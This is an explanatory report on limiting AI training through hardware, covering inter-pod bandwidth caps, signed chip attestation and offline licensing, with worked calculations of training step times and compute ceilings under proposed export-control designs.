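# Limiting the Scale of AI Training in Hardware: Bandwidth Caps and Signed Attestation in AI Chips

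## How large training runs use links between chips, and what signed attestation is

Companies build and run modern AI models on accelerators, which are chips optimised for the arithmetic of AI, such as data-center graphics processors (GPUs). The same chip can do both training, which adjusts a model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), and inference, which runs the finished model to answer users' requests. A large training run uses thousands of accelerators for weeks, and the chips exchange data over fast links throughout.

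The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and maintains the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that exporters check their buyers against. These rules can stop a sale, but *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observed that neither exporters nor Commerce officials had a reliable way to learn who held AI chips after export or how they were used. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The controls also treat honest buyers alike, whether they use a hundred chips to serve customers or ten thousand to train a frontier model (one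 at the leading edge of capability), because the chips are identical when they leave the factory.

Two proposals would build the distinction into the hardware. One is a bandwidth cap, which limits how much data per second can cross a link or leave a group of chips. In one version, the "fixed set", chips communicate at full speed only with preauthorised chips in their own group. BIS also included link speed in its first AI chip export rule in 2022. The other proposal is attestation, in which the chip signs reports about its own identity and state, and an outsider checks them.

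### Servers, pods and the data-center network

An accelerator sits in a server with ordinary processors and, usually, several other accelerators. Short, very fast links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, connect the accelerators to one another. Engineers call this level "scale-up", and a group of accelerators connected this way is a pod. A slower network, called "scale-out", connects servers and racks across the building.

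Pods have grown quickly. With the H100, which NVIDIA (2022) introduced four years ago, the usual pod was one server of eight chips. The company's current design puts 72 in a rack, and on 31 May NVIDIA (2026) announced that the newest generation of these racks, Vera Rubin, was ramping into full production. The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) lists announced NVLink groups of 144, 576 and 1,152 GPUs. Google's chips already form much larger pods: Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, describe one of 9,600 accelerators, and a data-center network that joins more than 134,000. (The word itself can mislead. NVIDIA sells a "Vera Rubin POD" of 40 racks with 1,152 GPUs, which contains many separate groups of 72.)

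Published link speeds are easy to misread. Network engineers count bits (b), while chip makers usually count bytes (B) of eight bits each. NVIDIA also adds the two directions of an NVLink connection together, whereas network speeds are conventionally stated for one direction. A Rubin GPU has 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 1.6 Tb/s of network bandwidth, which looks like a ratio of about two. Measured in one direction, they are 1,800 and 200 gigabytes per second, a ratio of nine. The table converts the per-GPU speeds from NVIDIA's NVLink specifications and its technical account of the Rubin platform.

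| Link | What it joins | Speed per GPU as quoted | One way |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink 4 (H100) | 8 GPUs in a server | 900 GB/s, both directions | 450 GB/s |
| NVLink 5 (Blackwell) | 8 or 72 GPUs | 1,800 GB/s, both directions | 900 GB/s |
| NVLink 6 (Rubin) | 72 GPUs in a rack | 3,600 GB/s, both directions | 1,800 GB/s |
| PCIe Gen 6 (Rubin) | a GPU and other devices in its server | 256 GB/s, both directions | 128 GB/s |
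| Data-center network (Rubin) | thousands of GPUs across racks | 1.6 Tb/s, one direction | 200 GB/s |

PCIe is the general-purpose connection inside nearly every server. It gives data a second way out of the chip, so a cap that covered only NVLink could be bypassed through PCIe. The network is often slower than its rated speed. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Scale-Up Networking* that several accelerators may share one network port, and that traffic passes through several switches and slows down when they are congested.

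### What the chips exchange during training

A language model learns from text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides each training step into four phases. In the forward pass, the model reads some text and predicts every next token. The backward pass then runs from the model's last layer to its first and computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. Because a chip's memory holds only part of a batch at a time, the chip repeats these two passes for each part and adds up the gradients. Finally, an optimisation algorithm uses the total to adjust the parameters. In the paper's worked example, a single GPU training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, processes 32,768 tokens at a time and runs both passes 16 times before each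 update. Large runs typically use one million to ten million tokens per step.

GPT-2 fits on one chip, but a model with 100 billion parameters is too large to train on one. Storing it at two bytes per parameter takes 200 GB, and training needs another four to ten times that much memory, while a Rubin GPU has 288 GB. Training on one chip would also take too long. Avesani and colleagues roughly estimate that one GPU would need more than three years to train a model of 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Developers therefore divide the work among chips in four main ways.

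Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups work separately through the forward and backward passes. They then add their gradients together, which is called gradient synchronisation, and every group receives the same total, so the copies stay identical. This exchange moves a lot of data, because there is a gradient for every parameter, but it happens only once per training step.

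Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across chips, which must repeatedly combine their partial results before the calculation can continue. Xu and colleagues calculate the bandwidth this requires for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters and 126 layers that Meta released in 2024. When eight chips process 8,192 tokens, each chip sends about 470 MB per exchange. Finishing an exchange in two milliseconds requires 235 GB/s one way, and finishing in one requires 470 GB/s. A single 800 Gb/s network port, which carries 100 GB/s, would take nearly five milliseconds, and the chips would wait that long many times in every pass.

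In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. Only neighbouring groups communicate. With good scheduling, the chips can compute on one portion of the batch while another is in transit, but if results arrive late, the next group sits idle.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer with experts contains many alternative sub-networks ("experts"), and each token uses only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens must travel to their experts and back. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) counts 116 such exchanges in one forward pass of a model the size of China's DeepSeek-V3, and the backward pass doubles the number. The traffic is uneven because some experts receive more tokens than others.

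In its run, Meta used tensor parallelism across 8 chips and pipeline parallelism across 16 stages, so one copy of the model occupied 128 chips. Xu and colleagues calculate that finishing in 60 days would take about 18,500 H100s, or 145 such copies working in data parallel. Meta reported using more than 16,000. At two bytes each, one copy's gradients total 810 GB, or 6.3 GB per chip. With the common "ring" method of summing gradients, each chip sends about twice that. At ten million tokens per step, a step in the 60-day run would last a little over three seconds. Gradient synchronisation therefore needs an average of only about 4 GB/s per chip. The real requirement is higher, because the chips can overlap only part of the exchange with useful computation, but it is still far below the hundreds of gigabytes per second that tensor parallelism needs in bursts.

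Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism, and expert parallelism where they can, on the fast links inside a pod, and let data and pipeline parallelism cross the slower network. *HybridEP* (2025) describes those last two as "bandwidth-friendly". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that data parallelism copes best with long delays because it communicates only twice per batch, while pipeline parallelism works better when bandwidth is scarce. Expert parallelism sometimes crosses the slower network too. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with each set of experts spread over eight servers, which created heavy traffic between the servers.

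Because of this division of labour, the traffic that leaves a pod in a large run is mostly gradient synchronisation. A large run needs this traffic, but it tolerates slow links better than most of what the chips exchange, so a bandwidth cap must be very tight to slow the run much.

### Why copies that serve users hardly need to communicate

Inference has no backward pass and no gradients. When one copy of a model can't serve all of a company's customers, the company installs more copies, and each answers its own requests. Xu and colleagues describe such copies as generally independent, meaning they do not normally exchange anything while producing a token. Their inputs and outputs are mostly text, which is a tiny amount of data compared with training traffic. A bandwidth cap between pods could therefore slow a training run that spans them while barely affecting inference.

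That holds as long as one copy fits inside one pod. Meta serves Llama 3.1 405B on two servers of eight H100s each. The split needs little bandwidth because the servers form a two-stage pipeline, and only about 33 KB per token passes between them during generation. Newer models are larger. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, and with a fifth of the memory reserved for other uses, its weights would fill 25 Rubin GPUs. They would fit easily in a 72-chip rack but not in a pod of eight, so a cap around a pod that small would slow down the customers it was meant to spare.

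### Measuring the size of a run

Researchers give the size of a training run as its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For an ordinary model in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, the total is approximately

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and puts extra duties on the developer. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*), but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

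If chips sustain 40% of their peak speed, as Xu and colleagues assume, a pod of eight H100s computing with 16-bit numbers would need about a century to reach the EU figure of 10^25 FLOP on its own. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips would need about five years. With 4-bit numbers, for which NVIDIA rates the Rubin GPU at 35 quadrillion training operations per second, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs would need under four months. Developers may not run every part of training at such low precision, or at 40% of that peak. Still, the largest run that fits inside one pod grows with every generation of hardware, and a cap on traffic between pods cannot limit it.

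### Signatures, roots of trust and tampering

A digital signature depends on a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If someone changes even one character, the check fails. When the keys are long enough, no practical computer can work out the private key from the public one.

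Attestation applies the same idea to a device. In the arrangement O'Gara and colleagues describe, a security module in the chip generates the key pair, and outsiders receive the public key in advance. The chip measures its own state, such as which firmware (its built-in control software) it has loaded, and the module signs the measurements. The party that operates the chips and makes a claim about them is called the prover, and the party that checks the claim is called the verifier.

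CNAS notes that many online games rely on a small security chip in the player's computer, called a "trusted platform module", to prevent cheating. The module records which software loaded when the computer started and signs the record. The game company's server checks the signature and can turn away a machine whose record shows unauthorised changes. A cheater can easily write a program that reports "no changes", but would find it much harder to produce the module's signature for that report. An AI accelerator's signed record might include the number of operations it has performed or the identities of the chips it is linked to.

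Attestation depends on the root of trust, the part of the chip that holds the private key. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false reports on any computer, and the verifier will accept them as valid. Attestation can also fail without a stolen key. If an operator feeds false readings to the meter that counts operations, the module will put a genuine signature on a false count. And if an owner submits genuine reports from a hundred chips but none from another nine thousand, the verifier learns nothing about what the nine thousand did. O'Gara and colleagues warn about this selective reporting, which is why they want to verify which chips a cluster contains as well as what each chip has done.

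Engineers distinguish between tamper-resistant devices, which are hard to open or alter, like a good safe, and tamper-evident devices, which may be easy to open but not without leaving a trace, like a medicine bottle with a seal under the cap. "Tamperproof" describes a goal that no chip has achieved. The owner of an exported accelerator has physical possession of it, as much time as the work requires, and possibly a government laboratory. CNAS cautions that designers of commercial security hardware do not typically plan for an attacker with such resources. Tamper evidence is useful only if an inspector can get to the chip and look at the seal.

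## Designs and calculations for capping bandwidth between groups of chips

When the United States tightened its export controls on AI chips in October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) used the same rule to ask the public what technical safeguards could justify exempting some chips. It wanted ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". The exemption would cover ECCN 3A090, the export category for advanced AI chips, and ECCN 4A090, the category for computers and assemblies that contain them.

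BIS's example was a bandwidth cap on a product that might contain up to 256 accelerators, along with ordinary processors and network cards, all joined by fast links. The product could exchange no more than 1 GB/s with anything outside it, "in at least one of the input or output direction". Each device might send the others a cryptographic signature, and a "tamperproof" root of trust in each device would hold the private keys. BIS thought this could constrain the largest training runs while allowing small and medium ones. It asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent, and for comments on their cost, time to market and likely demand.

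Capping a pod's traffic in one direction is enough to slow training. Every pod in a data-parallel run must send its own gradients and receive the total, so a cap on either direction delays the exchange. Capping only outgoing traffic would inconvenience customers less, because they could still load models and datasets quickly.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) cited the request as a sign of official interest and urged chip companies to start work early, because suppliers with the right security features might gain better access to restricted markets. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a similar incentive. It would lower an existing import allowance for chip buyers in some less trusted countries, and let them import more if the chips have a "High Security" certificate.

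### The fixed set

Three months after BIS's request, the American research institute RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues. Its subtitle repeats BIS's question almost word for word. Later writers credit the report with the idea of the "fixed set". O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, describe how such a pod would work.

The manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod and authorises each one to form fast links only with the others. In BIS's version, the chips enforce this by checking one another's signatures. Data can leave the pod only through a low-bandwidth channel. The chips also test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip attached to the pod, and stop working if they detect any.

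Chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators must replace them. In this design, the other chips in the fixed set would reject a replacement, so every failure would permanently shrink the pod unless someone could add the new chip to the authorised list after the pod had left the factory. O'Gara and colleagues say it is still an open question how to allow this without giving attackers a way to do the same.

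They also describe a looser design called the adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic ID and communicates with a limited number of other authorised chips. These need not belong to a predefined pod, so operators could rearrange their clusters more freely. A trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change the limit, and the chips periodically check its current value. However, an attacker who forged the authority's instructions could raise the limit.

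An attacker could get around either design by compromising a few devices. Data-parallel training only has to pass gradients between pods, so these devices could act as bridges and carry the gradients for all the others. One bridge with an uncapped 400 Gb/s network port could send 1.3 TB, the gradients of a 671-billion-parameter model, in under half a minute.

If the cap covers only NVLink, chips can still exchange data over PCIe through the host server, though more slowly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to PCIe to discourage this, but that would also delay legitimate traffic between each accelerator and its server.

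### Where the cap could sit

A cap is cheapest to implement in software. Data-center operators already use management tools that show how their clusters are configured. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that engineers could install simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, without buying equipment. Such a monitor counts bytes without reading them, so it reveals little about a customer's work. But the paper calls its own software version trivially spoofable, because the operator controls the computers it runs on. O'Gara and colleagues add that data centers use equipment and management tools from different suppliers, which makes it hard to enforce one limit across all of them.

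A limit in a driver, the software a computer uses to control a device, is also weak. NVIDIA used its drivers to block direct communication between RTX 4090 graphics cards, although the hardware could support it. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that Tiny Corp., a startup that builds AI computers, reverse-engineered the drivers and released versions without the block in June 2024. Firmware can be harder to replace than a driver, because manufacturers can build chips that load only firmware with a valid signature.

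Dedicated circuits in the chip would be even harder to bypass. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists hard-coded limits on connections as one option. Manufacturers could build these limits only into new chips, and owners could not remove them later, even for a purpose the government approved of. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimated that an on-chip fixed set would take three to five years to develop. It also cited a CNAS interview with an industry expert, who said the necessary compatibility between devices could be at least two years away.

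Encryption could enforce a limit on the number of connected chips. Each chip would encrypt all the data it sent to others, and an authority would issue decryption keys only to approved groups. A chip outside the group could not use the data it received. O'Gara and colleagues note that the H100 already has circuits for encrypting PCIe traffic, but this scheme would also need them on the NVLink ports. Customers have their own reason to want encrypted links, which protect valuable models from theft. Chips without the right circuits could instead answer occasional random identity checks, but this would be less secure.

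Network cards and switches could also enforce a cap, including on accelerators that companies already own. However, a card or switch has information only about the devices directly connected to it, which may not be enough to determine how many chips are working on the same job. A cap there would also slow traffic unrelated to AI. For example, a weather simulation spread across several pods exchanges data at the boundaries between regions at every time step. A research center could lose the use of its machine for large simulations even if it never trained a language model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test weather simulation or other non-AI work, so the size of the slowdown is unknown.

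Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the physical connections. They were considering how governments such as those of the United States and China might check each other's compliance with an agreement. In their design, operators wire chips into pods and connect the pods through equipment with a physical switch. The switch limits the connection to perhaps 1 Mb/s in one position and allows a normal 400 Gb/s in the other. Inspectors can check the switch's position in person or with security cameras, without access to the operator's code, data or models. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could develop the equipment in one to two years.

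The inspectors would also have to make sure that the pods had no hidden connections. A wireless link as fast as a 5G phone connection, about 500 Mb/s, could be enough for some forms of distributed training. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals.

A physical switch is easy to reverse. That helps if the rules change or large training runs become safe, but a government could also turn the fast network back on as soon as it left the agreement. The design suits a treaty that lets inspectors enter data centers. It suits the products BIS had in mind much less, because American officials might never see the buildings where those products end up.

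### How long each training step would take

In ordinary data-parallel training, each copy of the model must send one gradient per parameter at every step. If each pod holds one complete copy, the shortest possible exchange takes

time = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bandwidth cap.

The table applies this formula to models of several sizes, with two bytes per gradient. The results are calculated estimates that assume each pod sends its gradients once and receives the total once. The common ring method sends almost twice as much data, so it would take almost twice as long.

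| Parameters | Gradients per step | Cap of 1 GB/s per pod | Cap of 1 GB/s per chip, 72-chip pod | Cap of 1 Mb/s per pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 16 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 36 hours |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 140 seconds | 2 seconds | 13 days |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 810 seconds | 11 seconds | 75 days |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 1,342 seconds | 19 seconds | 124 days |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin take ten seconds as a reasonable step time for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. With a cap of 1 GB/s per pod, each step would take at least 1,342 seconds, or 134 times as long, and a 60-day run would take 22 years. For an 8-billion-parameter model, each step would take 16 seconds instead of ten, so the run would last 1.6 times as long. A 1 GB/s cap therefore slows large models much more than small ones, as BIS intended. At 1 Mb/s, even the small model would need a day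 and a half for every step, so the difference hardly matters.

The result depends heavily on whether the cap applies to a pod or to each chip. BIS's example sets 1 GB/s for the whole product or set. If a rule instead allowed 1 GB/s for each chip, a pod of 72 could send 72 GB/s, and the 671-billion-parameter model would need about 19 seconds per step, less than twice the normal time. A pod of 256 would need only about five seconds. The chips could complete that exchange during an ordinary ten-second step, so the cap might not slow the run at all. (The 600 GB/s threshold in the 2022 export rule applied to individual chips.)

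Developers could also adapt to the cap by training with larger batches. The size of a gradient exchange doesn't depend on how much text the model has processed since the last one, so doubling the batch halves the number of exchanges needed for the same amount of text. This helps only up to a point, because very large batches waste computation.

Splitting each copy of the model across several pods helps more. For example, Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama 3.1 405B are 16 million tokens per step and a normal step time of 6.2 seconds. Suppose a developer has 128 pods of 128 H100s, with each pod capped at 1 GB/s. If every pod holds a complete copy, each step takes 810 seconds, 131 times the normal time.

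Now suppose that eight pods share each copy of the model as a pipeline. Each pod holds one eighth of the model, so it sends only one eighth of the gradients, or 101 GB. It also sends intermediate results to the neighbouring pods. There are now 16 copies, so each processes a million tokens per step. At 33 KB per token, a pod in the middle of the pipeline sends 33 GB forward and 33 GB back. That brings the total to about 167 GB, and the step takes 167 seconds. The cap now slows training by a factor of 27, so a 60-day run would still take more than four years. But the pipeline makes each step almost five times as fast, without compression or skipped exchanges.

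Some kinds of training need less communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of a model's weights. If a developer trained 1% of a 671-billion-parameter model, the gradients would total about 13 GB and take about 13 seconds to send under a 1 GB/s cap.

Reinforcement learning is another exception. The model generates many answers and learns from their scores, so most of the work is inference. If the pods spent ten minutes generating answers before each update, a 1,342-second exchange would make the whole cycle about three times as long, whereas it would make the ten-second step 134 times as long. Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers may come to use most of their computing power to generate synthetic training data, which a bandwidth cap would not slow.

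### Setting the cap a hundred times below what training needs

Scher and Thiergart aimed to slow large training runs rather than make them impossible. They wanted a run to take about 100 times as long as it would on the same chips with normal networking, which they considered enough to deter a violation. A 60-day run would then take more than 16 years.

They chose a pod of 128 chips, the number that held one copy of Llama 3.1 405B in Meta's training run. A model of that generation can fit in the memory of about ten chips for inference, but they expected larger pods, perhaps up to about 128 chips, to serve users more efficiently. Pods beyond that size would benefit customers little but would let developers fit larger training runs inside them. An agreement could also restrict inference by using very small pods. For example, a pod of four H100s could not efficiently run a model as large as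 Llama 3.1 405B.

They then compared the traffic that training and inference need. In training, a pod has to send about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction. For inference, Meta reported about 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 chips. At 17 bits per token, that scales to 85 KB/s for 128 chips. Generated text needs less, about 17 KB/s. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

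Scher and Thiergart did not rely on all of that gap. They assumed that developers could make each gradient exchange 100 times smaller and exchange gradients 100 times less often, which would reduce the required bandwidth to 13.1 MB/s. To slow even this kind of run by a factor of 100, they proposed a cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) in each direction. BIS's example of 1 GB/s is 8,000 times higher than that cap and 76 times what such a run would need. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* expects limits on pods to bring modest benefits in the near term and to lose value as these training methods improve.

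The tighter cap would also slow training in a pipeline. Scher and Thiergart imagine a developer who claims to be running inference on 128 pods but has connected them into a single pipeline to train a very deep model. They assume that the pods pass 5,000 two-byte numbers between them for each token. The cap would then allow 12.5 tokens per second. Making the data 100 times smaller would raise the rate to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama.

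A cap this low would also cause problems for ordinary users. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators could switch to the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the model would load in about 16 seconds.

The pods could also use that window to exchange gradients. Ordinary training would then advance one step every two days, which is too slow to be useful. To keep its chips busy between windows, a developer would need a training method that could run about 28,000 steps without an exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a safer way to load models, in which a server trusted by the verifier first checks that the incoming data is an approved model. Loading also needs only incoming traffic, so an operator could lift the cap in that direction and keep it on outgoing traffic.

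Faster chips process more text, so they need more bandwidth for inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that current hardware can process up to about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU when running DeepSeek-R1. At two bytes per token, a pod of 72 GPUs would need 1.4 MB/s, more than 11 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart proposed in 2024. Scher and Thiergart thought operators could probably compress each token to less than one bit. At one bit per token, the pod would need 90 KB/s, just within the cap. Even with compression, a regulator would have to revise the cap regularly. BIS's 1 GB/s is about 700 times what this pod would need without compression.

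The gap between training and inference traffic remains large on this newer hardware. Training the same model with a ten-second step needs about 134 GB/s in each direction, more than 90,000 times the uncompressed inference traffic. A regulator therefore has plenty of room to set a cap between the two, as long as developers exchange full gradients at every step and customers mainly use text. Scher and Thiergart warn that a tight cap could prevent a pod from generating images, audio or video. They suggest limiting most pods to text and having inspectors watch the others more closely.

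### The largest run that fits inside one pod

The size of the largest run that a cap between pods leaves untouched is the number of chips in one pod, multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they sustain, and the length of the run. For 72 chips that each perform 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, 90 days at 40% of full speed gives

72 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

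That much computation could train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion tokens, or a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion. It is about one eighteenth of the EU's 10^25 threshold and one sixty-eighth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A university or a medium-sized company could therefore do substantial training without sending any gradients over the capped links.

The table repeats the calculation for other pods. The Rubin figures use the chip's 4-bit training speed throughout, so they are closer to an upper limit than to a typical run.

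| Pod | Assumed speed per chip (FLOP per second) | Largest run in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s | 1 × 10^15 | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| 256 H100s | 1 × 10^15 | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| 72 Blackwell GPUs | 2.5 × 10^15 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| 256 Blackwell GPUs | 2.5 × 10^15 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| 72 Rubin GPUs | 3.5 × 10^16 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 256 Rubin GPUs | 3.5 × 10^16 | 2.8 × 10^25 |

When BIS published its example, the H100 was NVIDIA's leading chip, and a set of 256 could perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. A set of 256 Rubin GPUs could perform up to 35 times as much, nearly three times the EU threshold, while still meeting the same bandwidth limit of 1 GB/s to the outside. Owners can also train for a full year instead of 90 days, which allows a run four times as large.

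Regulators would need to set their own maximum pod size, because manufacturers already build much larger pods. If a rule allowed pods of 9,600 chips, like Google's, the owner of one with chips as fast as Blackwell could perform about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days without sending any traffic outside the pod. Training Llama 3.1 405B took half that much computation.

Alternatively, a rule could limit the pod's total computing speed, so that the number of chips fell with each generation. A Rubin pod limited to the 8 × 10^23 FLOP that 256 H100s could perform would have only seven GPUs, with about 2 TB of memory in total. Kimi K3's weights take up 5.6 TB at two bytes per parameter. At four bits per parameter they would fit, taking up 1.4 TB, but the weights of a model 50% larger would not. A limit strict enough to preserve the 2023 ceiling on training would therefore leave little spare memory for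 serving the largest open-weight models.

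## Designs and calculations for signed attestation and chip licences

A cap on traffic between pods cannot limit a training run that fits inside one pod. Signed reports could, because a chip can count its own work however its owner connects it. Ordinary attestation only identifies the chip and the firmware it loaded, so designers have to add everything else, including the work count.

### How a verifier checks one chip

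At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own private key, often by burning random bits into microscopic fuses that nobody can reset. It then signs a certificate, a short file stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip with a particular serial number. In practice, the manufacturer uses a chain of certificates. It locks away its most important key, the root key, and uses it only to certify a few working keys, which certify individual chips. A verifier who knows the public half of the root key can check any chip the company makes.

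Each time the chip starts, it records what it loads. The first program sits in permanent memory, where the owner can't change it. Before starting the next piece of firmware, this program computes and stores the firmware's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single byte of the file changes. That piece of firmware then does the same for the one after it. Engineers call this measured boot. Altered firmware cannot hide, because the chip stores its hash before it begins to run. (Secure boot is stricter: the chip refuses to load firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature.)

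The verifier then sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip combines it with the stored hashes, signs the result with its private key, and returns this signed report with its certificates. The verifier checks that the certificates lead back to the root key, that the signature matches the chip's public key, and that the report contains the random number. Without that number, an owner could save a report made with approved firmware, install altered firmware, and keep sending the old report. Finally, the verifier compares the hashes with reference values, the known hashes of approved firmware.

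If everything matches, a genuine chip has started with approved firmware. The attestation report would be the same whether the chip then spent three months training a model with ten thousand other chips or answering customers' questions on its own.

### What the chips would have to count

To limit the size of a run, the signed report must also state how many operations the chip performed, how much data it exchanged, and with which other chips.

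O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities that a chip could meter. Arithmetic unit use indicates how much matrix multiplication the chip performed, and traffic on links such as NVLink indicates work spread over several chips. PCIe traffic rises when an owner loads training data or saves copies of a model. Energy use and clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, give a rougher measure of how heavily the owner used the chip.

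Some of these meters already exist. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the H100 tracks operations, memory accesses, power use, and NVLink and PCIe traffic. But engineers built these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for checking a determined adversary.

Even if chips count operations accurately, a rule that limits training compute has to specify whether repeated calculations count towards the limit. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds a third to the arithmetic. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the chips' counters would then show about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while the usual formula gives 3.8 × 10^25.

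A larger difficulty is that adding up the counts doesn't show whether the chips worked on the same training run. Suppose 10,000 H100s each report 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, about what one of them performs in 90 days at 40% of full speed. The total of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP could come from one training run at three times the EU threshold or from 10,000 unrelated small jobs, since each chip's count would be the same in both cases.

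Traffic counts can help to distinguish a pod that is serving a model from one that is helping to train it. With the figures from the previous section, a pod of 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 would exchange about 120 GB of text a day with the outside. A pod helping to train the same model in the ordinary way would send about 11.6 million GB a day. With the reductions that Scher and Thiergart assumed, the training traffic would fall to about 1,160 GB a day, less than ten times the inference traffic. A pod serving images or video to customers could easily exchange that much.

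Software can also try to recognise training from such measurements. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against developers who try to disguise their work.

### Licences that run out

Offline licensing adds a penalty to attestation, which only provides information. The chip meters its own use and loses performance when its licence runs out. "Offline" means the chip needs no permanent internet connection, since its owner can receive the licence as a small file and load it by hand. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

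In the version RAND described in 2024, a chip without a valid licence falls back to 1% of its performance. Ten thousand unlicensed H100s would match the performance of 100 licensed ones. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, an eighth of the EU threshold. An owner with 100,000 unlicensed chips could still pass the threshold in under ten months.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, designed a minimal chip licence that needs no new hardware. A regulator signs a licence containing the identity of one chip, a licence number, and an allowance of clock cycles. When the chip starts, it checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher number than any licence the chip has used before. The chip then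 records the number and starts counting down the allowance. At zero, it stops all computation until it finds another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.8 billion cycles per second, roughly the clock speed of an H100, the licence would last about six and a half days.

The design depends on memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Otherwise the owner could copy the chip's memory before using a licence, restore the copy afterwards, and use the same licence again. Fuses would prevent this, but Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used up one fuse and lasted six and a half days, 100 fuses would last less than two years. With month-long licences, the same fuses would last more than eight years, but a regulator who wanted to stop a dangerous project might have to wait up to a month for the chips to halt.

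A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a request containing a random number every time it started, and the regulator would sign that request. Old licences would then be useless, but every restart would require contacting the regulator.

Petrie also considers owners who load firmware from before the licensing rule. Rollback protection prevents this by storing the lowest version number that the chip may load. However, an owner who never updates can indefinitely exploit a flaw in any version that the chip still accepts. Owners could also stockpile licences, so before issuing more, the regulator could ask for attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. Because anyone with the regulator's private key could issue licences to every chip in the world, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators.

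A licence in these designs does not depend on the size of a run. The same file works for a chip that answers customers on its own and for a chip that trains a frontier model with thousands of others. A regulator can limit the total number of licences an owner receives, which also limits the owner's largest possible run. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 45,000 of Petrie's example licences, but a company that needed 45,000 licences for inference would also have enough for that run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests a way to distinguish the two uses. The regulator would issue new licences only after auditors received evidence that the owner's recent use complied with the rules. The regulator's ability to tell small runs from large ones would then depend on the quality of that evidence.

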